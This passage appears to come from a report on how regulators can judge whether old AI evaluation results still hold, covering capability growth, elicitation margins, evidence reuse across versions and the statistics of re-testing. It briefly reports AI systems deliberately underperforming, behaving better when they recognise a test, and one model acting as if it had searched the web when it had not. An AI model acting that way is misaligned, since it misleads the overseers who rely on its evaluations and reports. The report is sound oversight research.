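| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 2.7 times |

Suppose the best available model can handle four-hour hacking tasks, and a regulator considers eight hours dangerous. At the slower rate in the table, the best model six months later would handle tasks of about 6.7 hours, still below the limit. At AISI's newer rate, it would handle 9.7-hour tasks and exceed the limit. In November 2025, this gap would have looked wide enough for a review every six months, but three months later it would not have. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted.

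These estimates are uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it timed human experts on just over a third of the whole set and used estimated times for the rest. But the result doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out a single model from before Mythos Preview changed the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers spent eight hours trying to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, but a February measurement of how much Opus 4.6 helped people would have been a poor guide to the help available from AI four months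 later.

Progress inside the companies may be faster still. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That finding accounts for unreleased models, so a regulator who looks only at public ones could underestimate the pace.

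Other evidence points to slower progress in everyday work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. Using OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, Naam finds that from June to October 2026, the length of task AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

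Evaluation results can go out of date at different rates for different tasks. Models have improved fastest on tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, where a break-in either works or fails. Regulators should therefore assume that the results of hacking evaluations go out of date quickly. Results for work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research direction, may stay valid for longer.

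What the growth rates mean for a result that is six months old depends on how the regulator wants to use it:

- If the question is about the same model, the frontier's progress does not change what that model can do. It may even make the model less of a concern, because attackers have better ones to choose from.
- If the question is about a newer model, a reassuring result for the old one is weak evidence, since the best models may now handle tasks more than twice as long.
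- If the question is whether any available model can do something, a six-month-old "no" should count for very little where progress is as fast as it is in hacking.

### What a reassuring score is worth

In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use and misuse. Because elicitation methods may improve, the company adds safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

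OpenAI uses some tests to help rule out dangerous capabilities. This is reasonable only if the company can also argue that better elicitation would not raise the score to the limit. A regulator who is shown a low score should ask for that argument, especially since the framework calls only for "appropriate" margins without saying how large they should be.

McFadyen and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate how much a model's score might rise with a larger token budget. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase. Suppose a regulator's limit is 45% on a hacking test, and a model scores 38% with 5 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. Dividing the 2-point gain by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, gives 6.6 points per tenfold increase. If that rate continued, the model would score about 47% with 100 million tokens. Although the reported 40%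 is below the limit, the model might exceed it when used by an attacker with a larger budget.

If the score had barely risen between 5 and 10 million tokens, the regulator could worry less that more computing time would raise it. Better tools could still raise it, though. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both of ARC Prize's setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapted one, so the improvement came from remembering its reasoning and not from working longer. The regulator should therefore also compare the tools used in the old test with those an ordinary customer can get now.

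A low score should still count as evidence, because otherwise a developer would gain nothing from testing a safe model. If a model fails by a wide margin with good tools and its curve is flat, the regulator can reasonably rely on the result until better tools appear. If any of these conditions isn't met, the regulator can ask the developer to repeat only the tasks the model failed, using current tools and a larger budget.

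## How much testing does a new version need?

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks cannot repeat every evaluation each time, and a regulator has little reason to demand it if most of the old evidence still applies. The regulator first has to work out which evidence the change affects, and then how many trials any new tests would need to show that the risk has not risen.

### What carries over from the old version

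*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the term "projectibility" for the question of whether a test result supports a claim about untested cases. The answer depends on the claim. A model's score on 200 hacking tasks may be good evidence of how it would do on similar tasks, but weak evidence of whether it could attack a real company.

Reynolds compares the evidence with the claim on five points. The mismatches below are examples for a regulator who wants to apply an old hacking result to a new version.

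| Point | What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The exact system | The new version has different weights |
| Population | The rule for which cases count | The test used short tasks, but the claim is about long attacks |
| Conditions | Prompts, tools, settings and scoring | The new version comes with a web browser |
| Outcome | What the testers measured | The test counted stolen passwords, but the claim is about financial losses |
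| Period | The version and dates covered | The test predates a new method of attack |

A mismatch does not make the old result worthless, but someone has to show that the difference is harmless or test again.

After an update, testers can often keep their task definitions, rules for choosing cases, reference answers and scoring procedures. They can also keep evidence about parts of the system that did not change. But if the model itself has changed materially, claims about its outputs need new evidence. Reusing an existing test still saves a lot of effort, because a test such as AISI's Zero Energy takes far less work to run than to build.

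Reynolds imagines a law firm whose AI assistant drafts memos for lawyers to review. Of 200 reviewed memos on one type of question, one has a serious defect. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious defects could be as high as 2.35%. This is below the firm's limit of 3%, so the firm can rely on the assistant for more questions of that type. If the supplier then updates the model, the firm can keep its scoring rules, but it has no evidence about the new version's memos. Reynolds classes the claim about a later version as "unresolved", meaning the firm should not assume the new version is either safe or unsafe.

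Evidence about an unchanged part of a system can also stop applying, because that part's performance may depend on the part that changed. Suppose the old model made 20 errors in 100 memos, 18 of them invented citations and two of them missing cases, and the lawyers caught every invented citation but neither missing case. They caught 90% of the errors. If the new model makes only ten errors in 100 memos, but eight are missing cases, the same lawyers following the same procedure would catch 20%, and the number of uncaught errors would rise from two to eight. A developer that reused the 90% figure would expect only one uncaught error.

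*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that a new version can score higher on average and still get questions wrong that the old version got right. The study also looked for a warning sign that would pick out those questions, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, but no single sign worked across all the tasks and updates. Testers therefore can't yet find the affected questions without running them, and regulators should ask for results on each task as well as the total.

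### Matching evidence to a change

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a systematic way to decide which evidence a change affects. An Evidence Validity Register would contain a record for each piece of evidence behind a decision to use an AI system. Each record holds:

- the claim, with links to the test and logs that support it
- the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards
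- the test conditions, the date, the uncertainty and the person responsible
- a review date and, if needed, an expiry date
- the events that would undermine the evidence, and what to do if they occur
- the components the evidence depends on, and whether permission to use the system depends on the evidence.

The record lists each dependence as critical, relevant or peripheral. Whoever changes a component classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major change. The two classifications together determine the default response.

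| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| In a relevant way | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can't support new decisions until someone runs the test again, though it can support the existing permission until a set deadline. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim, which becomes unresolved. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, so a developer can't avoid retesting by leaving the list empty.

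Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds up to a limit. Separate software on the company's server blocks larger refunds. Suppose the company upgrades the refund tool, which the agent uses to request payments. Srivastava does not work through a tool upgrade, so the dependencies below are assumptions.

| Evidence | Dependence on the refund tool | Minor upgrade | Major upgrade |
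|---|---|---|---|
| The server blocked all 60 forced attempts at a refund over the limit | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Staff intervened in time in all ten monitoring drills | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| All 60 forced attempts to see another customer's data failed | None | No effect | No effect |

After a minor upgrade, the company would repeat the refund test, have someone check the drills and keep the privacy result. It would also need new permission to run the agent, because in Srivastava's example any new version of a tool ends the existing permission. A regulator could likewise require a new decision after each upgrade but let most of the old evidence count towards it.

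Nobody appears to have used the register in practice. Srivastava presents it as a proposal, has not validated any of the framework empirically, and has released only a short script that applies the table to the invented agent. The cost of keeping the records is unknown. The method also relies on developers to label changes honestly and competently, since a developer could call a major upgrade minor or leave out an important dependency. It has no rule for many patches that add up to a large change, though Srivastava advises users to set a limit.

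Tracking dependencies can reveal problems that a regulator would miss by checking only whether old and new answers match. *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* (2026) describes a synthetic case in which the evidence behind a stored decision had changed but still produced the same amount. All four stored values were correct, but three no longer had current evidence to support them. Once the researchers regenerated the evidence, they could reuse two later records.

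### Showing that a risk has not increased

When a retest is necessary, the regulator usually wants to know whether the new version is materially more dangerous than the old one. Similar scores on a small test aren't enough to rule that out. If two versions succeed in 10 of 50 attempts each, the new one's true success rate could still be about 13 points higher, at the 95% confidence level. An ordinary significance test would find no difference, but only because 50 attempts each are too few to detect one.

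A non-inferiority test requires evidence that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Medical researchers use such tests to compare new treatments with existing ones. For a dangerous capability, "worse" means a higher success rate. The tester first assumes that the new version's rate is higher by at least the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be unlikely if it were true. A developer could use this method for the benchmark comparison in the EU code, though the code gives no figure for the margin.

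The number of trials each model needs is approximately:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

- *p* is the success rate the tester expects from both versions.
- *δ* is the margin, the smallest increase that the regulator would consider material.
- *z₁* reflects the accepted risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. For a one-sided risk of 5%, it is 1.645.
- *z₂* reflects the test's power, the chance of passing a version that is no worse. For 80% power, it is 0.842.

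The formula follows from how much the results vary by chance. A single trial has a variance of p(1 − p), so the difference between two success rates, each based on *n* trials, has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root of that variance. The margin must equal z₁ + z₂ standard errors, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

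Suppose the old version succeeds 20% of the time and the regulator sets a margin of 5 percentage points:

1. 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
2. (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 6.18
3. 0.32 × 6.18 / 0.05² ≈ 791, which rounds up to 792 independent trials per model.

With that many trials, the standard error is about 2 points. The new version passes if its measured rate is less than about 1.7 points above the old one's. If the old version scored 20%, the new version would pass at 21% but not at 22%.

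| Expected success rate | Margin | Power | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 80% | 792 |
| 20% | 5 points | 90% | 1,097 |
| 50% | 5 points | 80% | 1,237 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 80% | 3,166 |
| 20% | 1 point | 80% | 19,785 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed. This is affordable for short questions but not for long tasks. At $168 a run, 792 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $133,000. AISI made twelve attempts, for which the formula gives a margin of roughly 40 points, so a comparison of that size could rule out only a very large increase.

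The regulator can't choose the margin by formula. The same five-point rise means a quarter more successful attacks if the rate starts at 20%, but six times as many if it starts at 1%. The regulator should set the margin before seeing the results, as with the pass marks in the FDA's change control plans.

Testers can use fewer trials by giving both versions the same tasks. In the formula, the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results then replaces 2p(1 − p). If they differ on 10% of tasks, 248 tasks are enough, compared with 792 if their results are unrelated. But a developer can't assume that an update changes few results, since in the study of six updates, some individual answers got worse even when the average improved.

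The tester may also be able to reuse the old version's trials and test only the new version. This works only if everything else stayed the same, including the tools, computing budget and scoring. Published scores from other testers are a poor baseline because they often differ by more than the 5-point margin and lack basic settings. Reuel and colleagues found that, where developers and outsiders had reported on the same things, developers' reports included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders' reports included 16.6%.

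### When failures are rare

Some failures are so harmful that even a rate of 1% would be unacceptable, yet an evaluation may find none. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 trials. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Because that is below 5%, the tester can rule out a rate of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level, but not a rate slightly below 1%. At a million requests a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers.

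If a model has no failures in *n* trials, the highest rate still consistent with the result is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed for three limits:

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Comparing two versions is no easier. If an old version fails once in 10,000 uses and a new one fails once in 200, the new one fails 50 times as often. It would still have about a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and the two versions would then look identical.

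Very large samples can also help limit how often unknown kinds of failure could occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 700,000 samples to search for new kinds of failure. The researchers decided in advance that if they found fewer than ten examples of every new kind, they would conclude that none occurs more than about 0.003% of the time. A failure at that rate would produce about 20 examples on average, so finding fewer than ten would be very unlikely. The conclusion assumes that there are at most ten new kinds of failure and that the search never misses a kind with at least ten examples.

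### Assumptions that AI tests break

These calculations treat each trial as independent, but evaluators often run the same task many times. Suppose a tester runs 80 tasks ten times each, for a total of 800 trials. If a model that solves a task once usually solves it again, the repeats add little information about other tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 800 trials provide only about as much information as 145 independent ones.

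Repeats are still useful for learning about a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A single run matched the majority safety label from the 20 runs only 92.5% of the time, and three runs raised this to 95%. A tester should therefore spend the budget on more prompts when estimating an overall failure rate, but repeat a prompt when checking whether the model will comply with that specific dangerous request.

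The calculations also assume accurate scoring, but an AI judge often does the scoring and may give a different verdict when run again on the same item. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) treats 5% as the typical rate at which this happens with judges based on Claude or Gemini. On that assumption, about 185 items are enough to detect a further 5 percentage points of inconsistency, but detecting a further 3 points takes 477. A regulator should check that both tests used the same judge, because a new judge could create or hide a difference between the versions.

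Careless testing makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose the old version's true success rate is 20% and the new one's is 26%, but the testers' tools crash in half the runs. The measured rates would be 10% and 13%, so a 6-point increase would look like a 3-point increase. Weak elicitation has the same effect, because two models that fail for lack of good tools will seem equally safe. The regulator should ask for evidence that the test can detect a difference, for example by including a model already known to be more capable.

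Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Srivastava points out that the number of attempted attacks depends on the system and its safeguards, so results hold only for the version and level of effort tested. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it repeatedly instead of drawing a new one at random. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. In both cases, more trials would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

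### Why reused tests flatter new versions

Reusing the same test makes versions easier to compare, but each use can make the test less reliable. A developer keeps changes that raise the score. Some of these gains are real, and others come from quirks of the particular questions. Over many rounds the lucky gains add up, and the score overstates how well the model would do on new questions. This can happen even if the developer did not train on the questions or intend to cheat.

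The FDA has studied the reuse of test data because good medical test data are expensive and manufacturers want to use them more than once. In experiments shown on its page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers repeatedly retrained several kinds of model and tested them on the same small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. A method called Thresholdout, which limits what developers learn from the test data, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

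In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues measured how often reusing test data leads to a wrong approval. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. They simulated a developer that began with the best possible model, so that every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Each test was supposed to have no more than a 10% chance of approving a worse model. In 75% of the simulations, at least one worse model was approved. By the end, the model appeared from the tests to have improved, when on average it had become worse.

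Under their remedy, the developer learns only whether each version passed, not its score, which gives it less to tune against. The tester also sets a limit, such as 10%, on the chance of ever approving a worse version, and divides it among the tests. Dividing it equally among every test the developer might take is simplest, but then hardly any version could pass. Each pass or fail could lead the developer to try something different next, so 15 rounds allow for 32,767 possible tests, and each would get a tiny share of the limit.

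Feng and colleagues therefore developed less wasteful methods. When a version passes, its share of the error allowance goes to later tests. The methods also account for how similar successive versions are. In one of them, the developer describes in advance how it expects to update the model, much as in a predetermined change control plan. In a simulation with 15 rounds and mostly beneficial updates, the simple method led to two approved updates on average, and this one led to 5.5.

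The remedy works only if someone other than the developer controls the test. AI developers usually run their own evaluations and see every answer, so they can tune their models to pass them. A government institute could instead keep the tasks secret and tell the developer only whether a version passed, while giving the regulator the full logs.

Another remedy is to write new test cases for every version. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, explain why this may be necessary. In principle, a version could match a sound method on every stored test case and be wrong on everything else, and retesting on the stored cases would never expose it. They also simulated AI systems that kept changing while making statistical decisions. In one of two examples, versions with too many false positives passed a fixed benchmark in 20% of runs. In the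 other, no such version passed, because the benchmark happened to cover the situations in which the bad updates failed.

### Changes that inherit validity

Some changes need no new trials because a mathematical argument already covers them. Sun and colleagues proved this in October 2026 for AI analysts, systems that examine data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion. One example is a system that decides whether a generic drug delivers the same dose to the body as the original. The aim is to keep the chance of a false positive, declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not, below 5%. If one version meets this limit, it will still meet it after any of five kinds of change.

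| Change | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot affect any decision | New report formatting | Proof that the same code runs on the same inputs |
| It keeps the same permitted procedures | A different language model or prompt | The software confines the model to those procedures, and they are valid even if the model picks the most favourable one |
| It only sends more cases to a human | A stricter rule for asking for review | The human cannot turn a referred case into a positive finding |
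| It gives a positive finding only where a standard analysis would | An extra check that can only block a finding | Proof from the way the system is built, and a standard analysis that meets the limit |
| It chooses among approved analyses | Choosing by the study design declared in advance | The choice is independent of the data and randomness the analyses use |

Any other change needs validation on newly simulated data. The tester freezes the new version, simulates studies in which the right answer is "no", and counts how often the version wrongly returns "yes". The version can be used only if the upper confidence bound on that error rate is below the limit in every scenario. Each update may use only a small share of a fixed error allowance, and the shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds it. This keeps the chance of ever approving a version above the limit below 0.5%, however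 many updates the developer proposes.

A developer can replace the whole language model without a new test only because the model does so little. It chooses which permitted procedure to run, while ordinary code calculates every number and makes the decision. Without those restrictions, replacing the model can make an agent far less reliable. Sun and colleagues cite a different agent, which was meant to keep false positives at 10%. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 raised its false positive rate from 8.2% to 78%.

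The proof limits only false positives in statistical decisions, so a new version could miss more real effects than its predecessor and still inherit its validity guarantee. The guarantee applies only to the scenarios tested, and only if real data resemble the simulated data and the system can't tell a simulated study from a real one. General-purpose models often recognise tests. They also produce open-ended text and code, so nobody can list every procedure they might follow and check each one in advance.

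A regulator could still apply the same reasoning to a safeguard that works independently of the model. In Srivastava's refund example, a major change to the model invalidates the evidence from the 60 blocked attempts, because that test was only a sample. If the company proved that the server's code rejects every refund over the limit, whatever the model requests, the proof would still hold after a change of model. It would not show that the new model gives customers correct information or refuses to help with fraud below the limit, so those claims would need new tests.

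## Can a regulator ever treat an AI evaluation as settled?

A proof can settle what a tightly restricted system will do. For general-purpose models, regulators mostly have test results, and some researchers argue that no test can settle whether such a model is safe. If they are right, a regulator should never accept an earlier evaluation as proof of safety, however recent or careful it is.

### The argument for "never"

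Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make the argument most fully. It has four steps:

1. A regulator who approves a product before sale uses tests to predict how it will behave in situations nobody tested.
2. Such a prediction needs a causal theory, meaning an explanation of what makes the product succeed or fail.
3. Nobody has a causal theory of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.
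4. Passing a test therefore guarantees nothing about a model's behaviour after release, and nobody can calculate the remaining risk.

Car crash tests illustrate the second step. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know how speed and construction affect the outcome. One test covers many possible crashes. An AI model uses billions of correlations learned from data, and researchers don't know which features of a request determine its answer. It may pass a test by relying on accidental patterns in the questions.

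Stanovsky and colleagues showed that small changes in how a test's requests are written can change a model's safety score. They took 160 harmful requests from an existing test and used software to write each in 20 ways, changing details such as capital letters and punctuation but keeping the meaning. The scores of most of the 11 models they tested varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and one model's score varied by 20 points. For a typical model, about a quarter of the comparisons between two wordings showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one in twenty.

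This is good evidence against relying on a score from a single wording, but weaker evidence that nobody can estimate the risk, because a tester can try 20 wordings, measure the variation and report the worst result. The models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), so the figures may not apply to leading models.

A mathematical result gives the fourth step firmer support. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only when a request has some feature that is rare in tests but common in use. For example, a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads might fail in a snowy region. Suppose the feature appears in one test case in 10,000 but in half of real cases, and an unsafe model always fails when it appears. With 1,000 random tests, even the best method of estimating the failure rate would be wrong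 by an average of at least 11 percentage points in the worst case. A tester would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once.

Srivastava's result doesn't show that real models have such hidden weaknesses, although a model that behaves worse when its prompts don't look like a test would be an example. The limit applies to testers who see only a model's answers. They can do better if they can examine its internals and draw test cases from real use.

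Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop approving models based on benchmarks and instead regulate how models are used. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need human oversight and audits of real results, while low-risk uses would carry warnings. This proposal addresses malfunctions but not misuse, since a warning label won't stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model to plan an attack. A regulator concerned about misuse still has to decide how much to rely on earlier tests.

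### Assumptions a developer should justify

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) take a less absolute position in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that a failure to find dangerous capabilities supports a claim of safety only if several assumptions hold. They would require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts to review them. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

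The table gives their view of three assumptions about existing models.

| Assumption | When people might misuse the model | When the model might cause harm on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Possibly justifiable, if they can find every route that an attacker could | Much harder to justify, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | Possibly justifiable, with enough expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify, because the model may not need the tested skill |
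| Evaluators have brought out the model's full capability | Possibly justifiable, if evaluators have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify, because the model may deliberately underperform |

Predicting the danger of future models requires more assumptions. For example, developers often watch for a less dangerous skill that should appear before the dangerous one, such as basic programming before the ability to write hidden flaws into complex software. This works only if the later skill requires the early one, and if the gap between them is long enough for someone to notice and act. Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could rigorously justify either assumption in 2024.

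The first assumption in the table is easy to get wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Private tests may fill some of these gaps, but a regulator who receives only public scores should not treat them as evidence about loss of control. The paper argues that evaluations of AI agents do show the general direction of a model's performance, but that researchers overstate their precision.

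A regulator could require developers to state their assumptions without requiring them to stop development if they don't. For example, if a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, the regulator could ask why an attacker would need the skills the test measured, and rely on the result only as far as the answer is convincing.

### What tests can settle

The argument that regulators can never treat an evaluation as settled applies only to reassuring results, which they use to predict that something won't happen. Regulators don't need a theory to accept that a model can do what testers saw it do.

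A causal theory may not be essential, even for reassuring results. Medicines regulators often rely on statistical evidence from trials when nobody knows how a drug works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* presents this argument from Alex John London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. A US drug labelling rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires the label to disclose when a drug's mode of action is unknown.

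Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when a drug causes unexpected harm, scientists can correct their causal theory, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. Lithium weakens this reply because doctors have used it for decades without such a theory. But the comparison between drugs and AI models has other problems. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* points out that knowledge of how drugs work informs their approval in many ways, so trials are not the only evidence.

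Drug trial results may also carry over to new settings better than AI trial results do. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) quote the example of a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures reflect the quality of a tool and its training data, which people can examine without an explanation for each output. Their answer is fair for an eye scanner, but nobody can list the settings in which people will use a chatbot.

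Carpenter and Ezell add that the harms drug regulators look for usually occur often enough for regulators to estimate their probability. Tests of advanced AI, however, may leave out harms nobody has imagined, much as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They do not conclude that the problem is impossible to solve, because better tests and institutions could change the situation.

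No published rebuttal of *Beyond Benchmarks* appears to exist. The closest thing to a reply is *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), and Gadi Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*. Levy and Perl accept the criticism of benchmarks but argue that regulators can still certify narrower claims. A regulator would publicly set an acceptable failure rate and define the conditions in which it applies. A tester would then sample those conditions and calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. Repeating the procedure after an update would either confirm or invalidate the certificate.

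On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, this method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers. But it excludes deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions often fail when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. The method also becomes impractical for very low failure rates. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The inequality they rely on would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate a rate that precisely.

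Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, finds a similar limit when a model may have seen the test questions in training. If the tester sees only the model's answers to those questions, accurate evaluation is possible only when a small set of inputs accounts for nearly all cases. This might be true of a program that sorts a few standard forms, but not of an open-ended chatbot. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), regulators also can't reliably enforce rules about accuracy for the worst-served group of users by sampling a model's outputs, because companies can use randomisation to game those rules.

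Comparing a new model with an old one needs less theory than predicting its behaviour from scratch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations with a new model and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, their estimates correlated strongly with the rates they later measured in use (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8.

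An old rate can therefore be a sensible first estimate for common misbehaviour, but some rates will change a lot. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched the web, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real software closely enough. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures by measuring how likely each request is to cause one and extrapolating from the most dangerous requests. These forecasts can depend heavily on which requests the tester starts with.

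In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, though they call current understanding primitive. The work they describe mostly predicts average behaviour and does not set limits on how bad the worst case could be, so it would not yet reassure a regulator worried about a rare catastrophe.

A regulator can treat a narrow claim about an AI model as settled, such as "this version fails on fewer than 1% of requests of this type", if the sampling was sound and the conditions still hold. No current test can settle a claim as broad as "this model is safe". For any claim that isn't settled, the regulator has to decide whether more testing is worth the cost.

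### When a re-test is worth its cost

A re-test is worth paying for when

p × d × L > C

- *p* is the chance that the old conclusion no longer holds.
- *d* is the chance that a re-test would reveal this.
- *L* is the loss the regulator could then avoid.
- *C* is the cost of the re-test, including any delay.

Suppose a re-test costs €2 million, has a 70% chance of detecting a real change, and could avoid a loss of €1 billion (these figures are invented). The re-test is worth its cost if the probability that the old conclusion no longer holds is above 2 million ÷ (0.7 × 1 billion), or about 0.29%. If the regulator puts that probability at 2%, the expected saving is €14 million, so it should re-test.

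A cheaper check may change that decision. Suppose a short benchmark catches 90% of changed models and passes 80% of unchanged ones. Of 100,000 models like this one, 2,000 would have changed, and 200 of those would pass. Of the 98,000 unchanged models, 78,400 would pass. The chance that a model that passes has changed is therefore 200 ÷ 78,600, or about 0.25%. This is just below the threshold, so the regulator can accept the old result. If the model fails the check, the chance rises to about 8.4% and the regulator should run the full re-test.

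The check avoids a €2 million re-test in 78.6% of cases, but it also lets some changed models through. On these figures its net value is only about €172,000, so a check that cost more than that would be worse than going straight to the re-test.

The decision to accept is also fragile:

| Initial estimate of p | Chance of a change after passing the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% | Accept |
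| 2% | 0.25% | Accept |
| 2.5% | 0.32% | Re-test |
| 4% | 0.52% | Re-test |

The regulator should re-test if the initial estimate of the chance that the old conclusion no longer holds is above about 2.2%, but nobody can tell 2% from 2.5% by judgement alone. It takes many past re-tests to narrow the estimate. If one of 50 comparable re-tests had overturned the old conclusion, the best estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. The quality of the check matters just as much. If it catches 88% of changes instead of 90%, the regulator should re-test even with the original 2% estimate.

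*L* is even harder to estimate. California's SB 53 offers a starting point, because it defines catastrophic risk partly by more than $1 billion in damage. But most mistaken approvals would not end in catastrophe. If one in 100 led to a €1 billion loss, *L* would be €10 million and the threshold for p would rise from 0.29% to about 29%. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to estimate such risks without earlier data, and that there is no agreed method for modelling them.

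*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) considers a related decision, whether to retrain a model. It suggests halving and doubling each cost estimate to see whether the decision changes. If it does, that cost is worth measuring more accurately. A regulator could do the same with p, d and L, and re-test if it can't narrow the range and the possible harm is severe.

The formula can also mislead if the re-test is poor. If the re-test had a 5% chance of revealing a change, the expected saving in the original example would be only €1 million, less than the re-test would cost. The regulator should not run that re-test, but the expected loss is still €20 million, so it needs a better test or stronger safeguards before accepting the old result.

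*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) develops a related model for companies and shows that an evaluation has no value if nobody can act on what it finds. It also derives how often to evaluate. When sampling error is small, quadrupling the cost of an evaluation doubles the best interval between evaluations, while quadrupling the rate of drift halves it. Zhang and Esposito applied the model to an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 scored recordings. After about five weeks, the uncertainty from unexplained drift was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a recorded update. The estimate is imprecise and covers one product, but it shows that a regulator could base p partly on measurements.

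### Four changed models

Carpenter and Ezell point out that a newly trained model may be almost identical to an old one. Whether a model counts as new therefore matters less than which earlier conclusions the change could affect.

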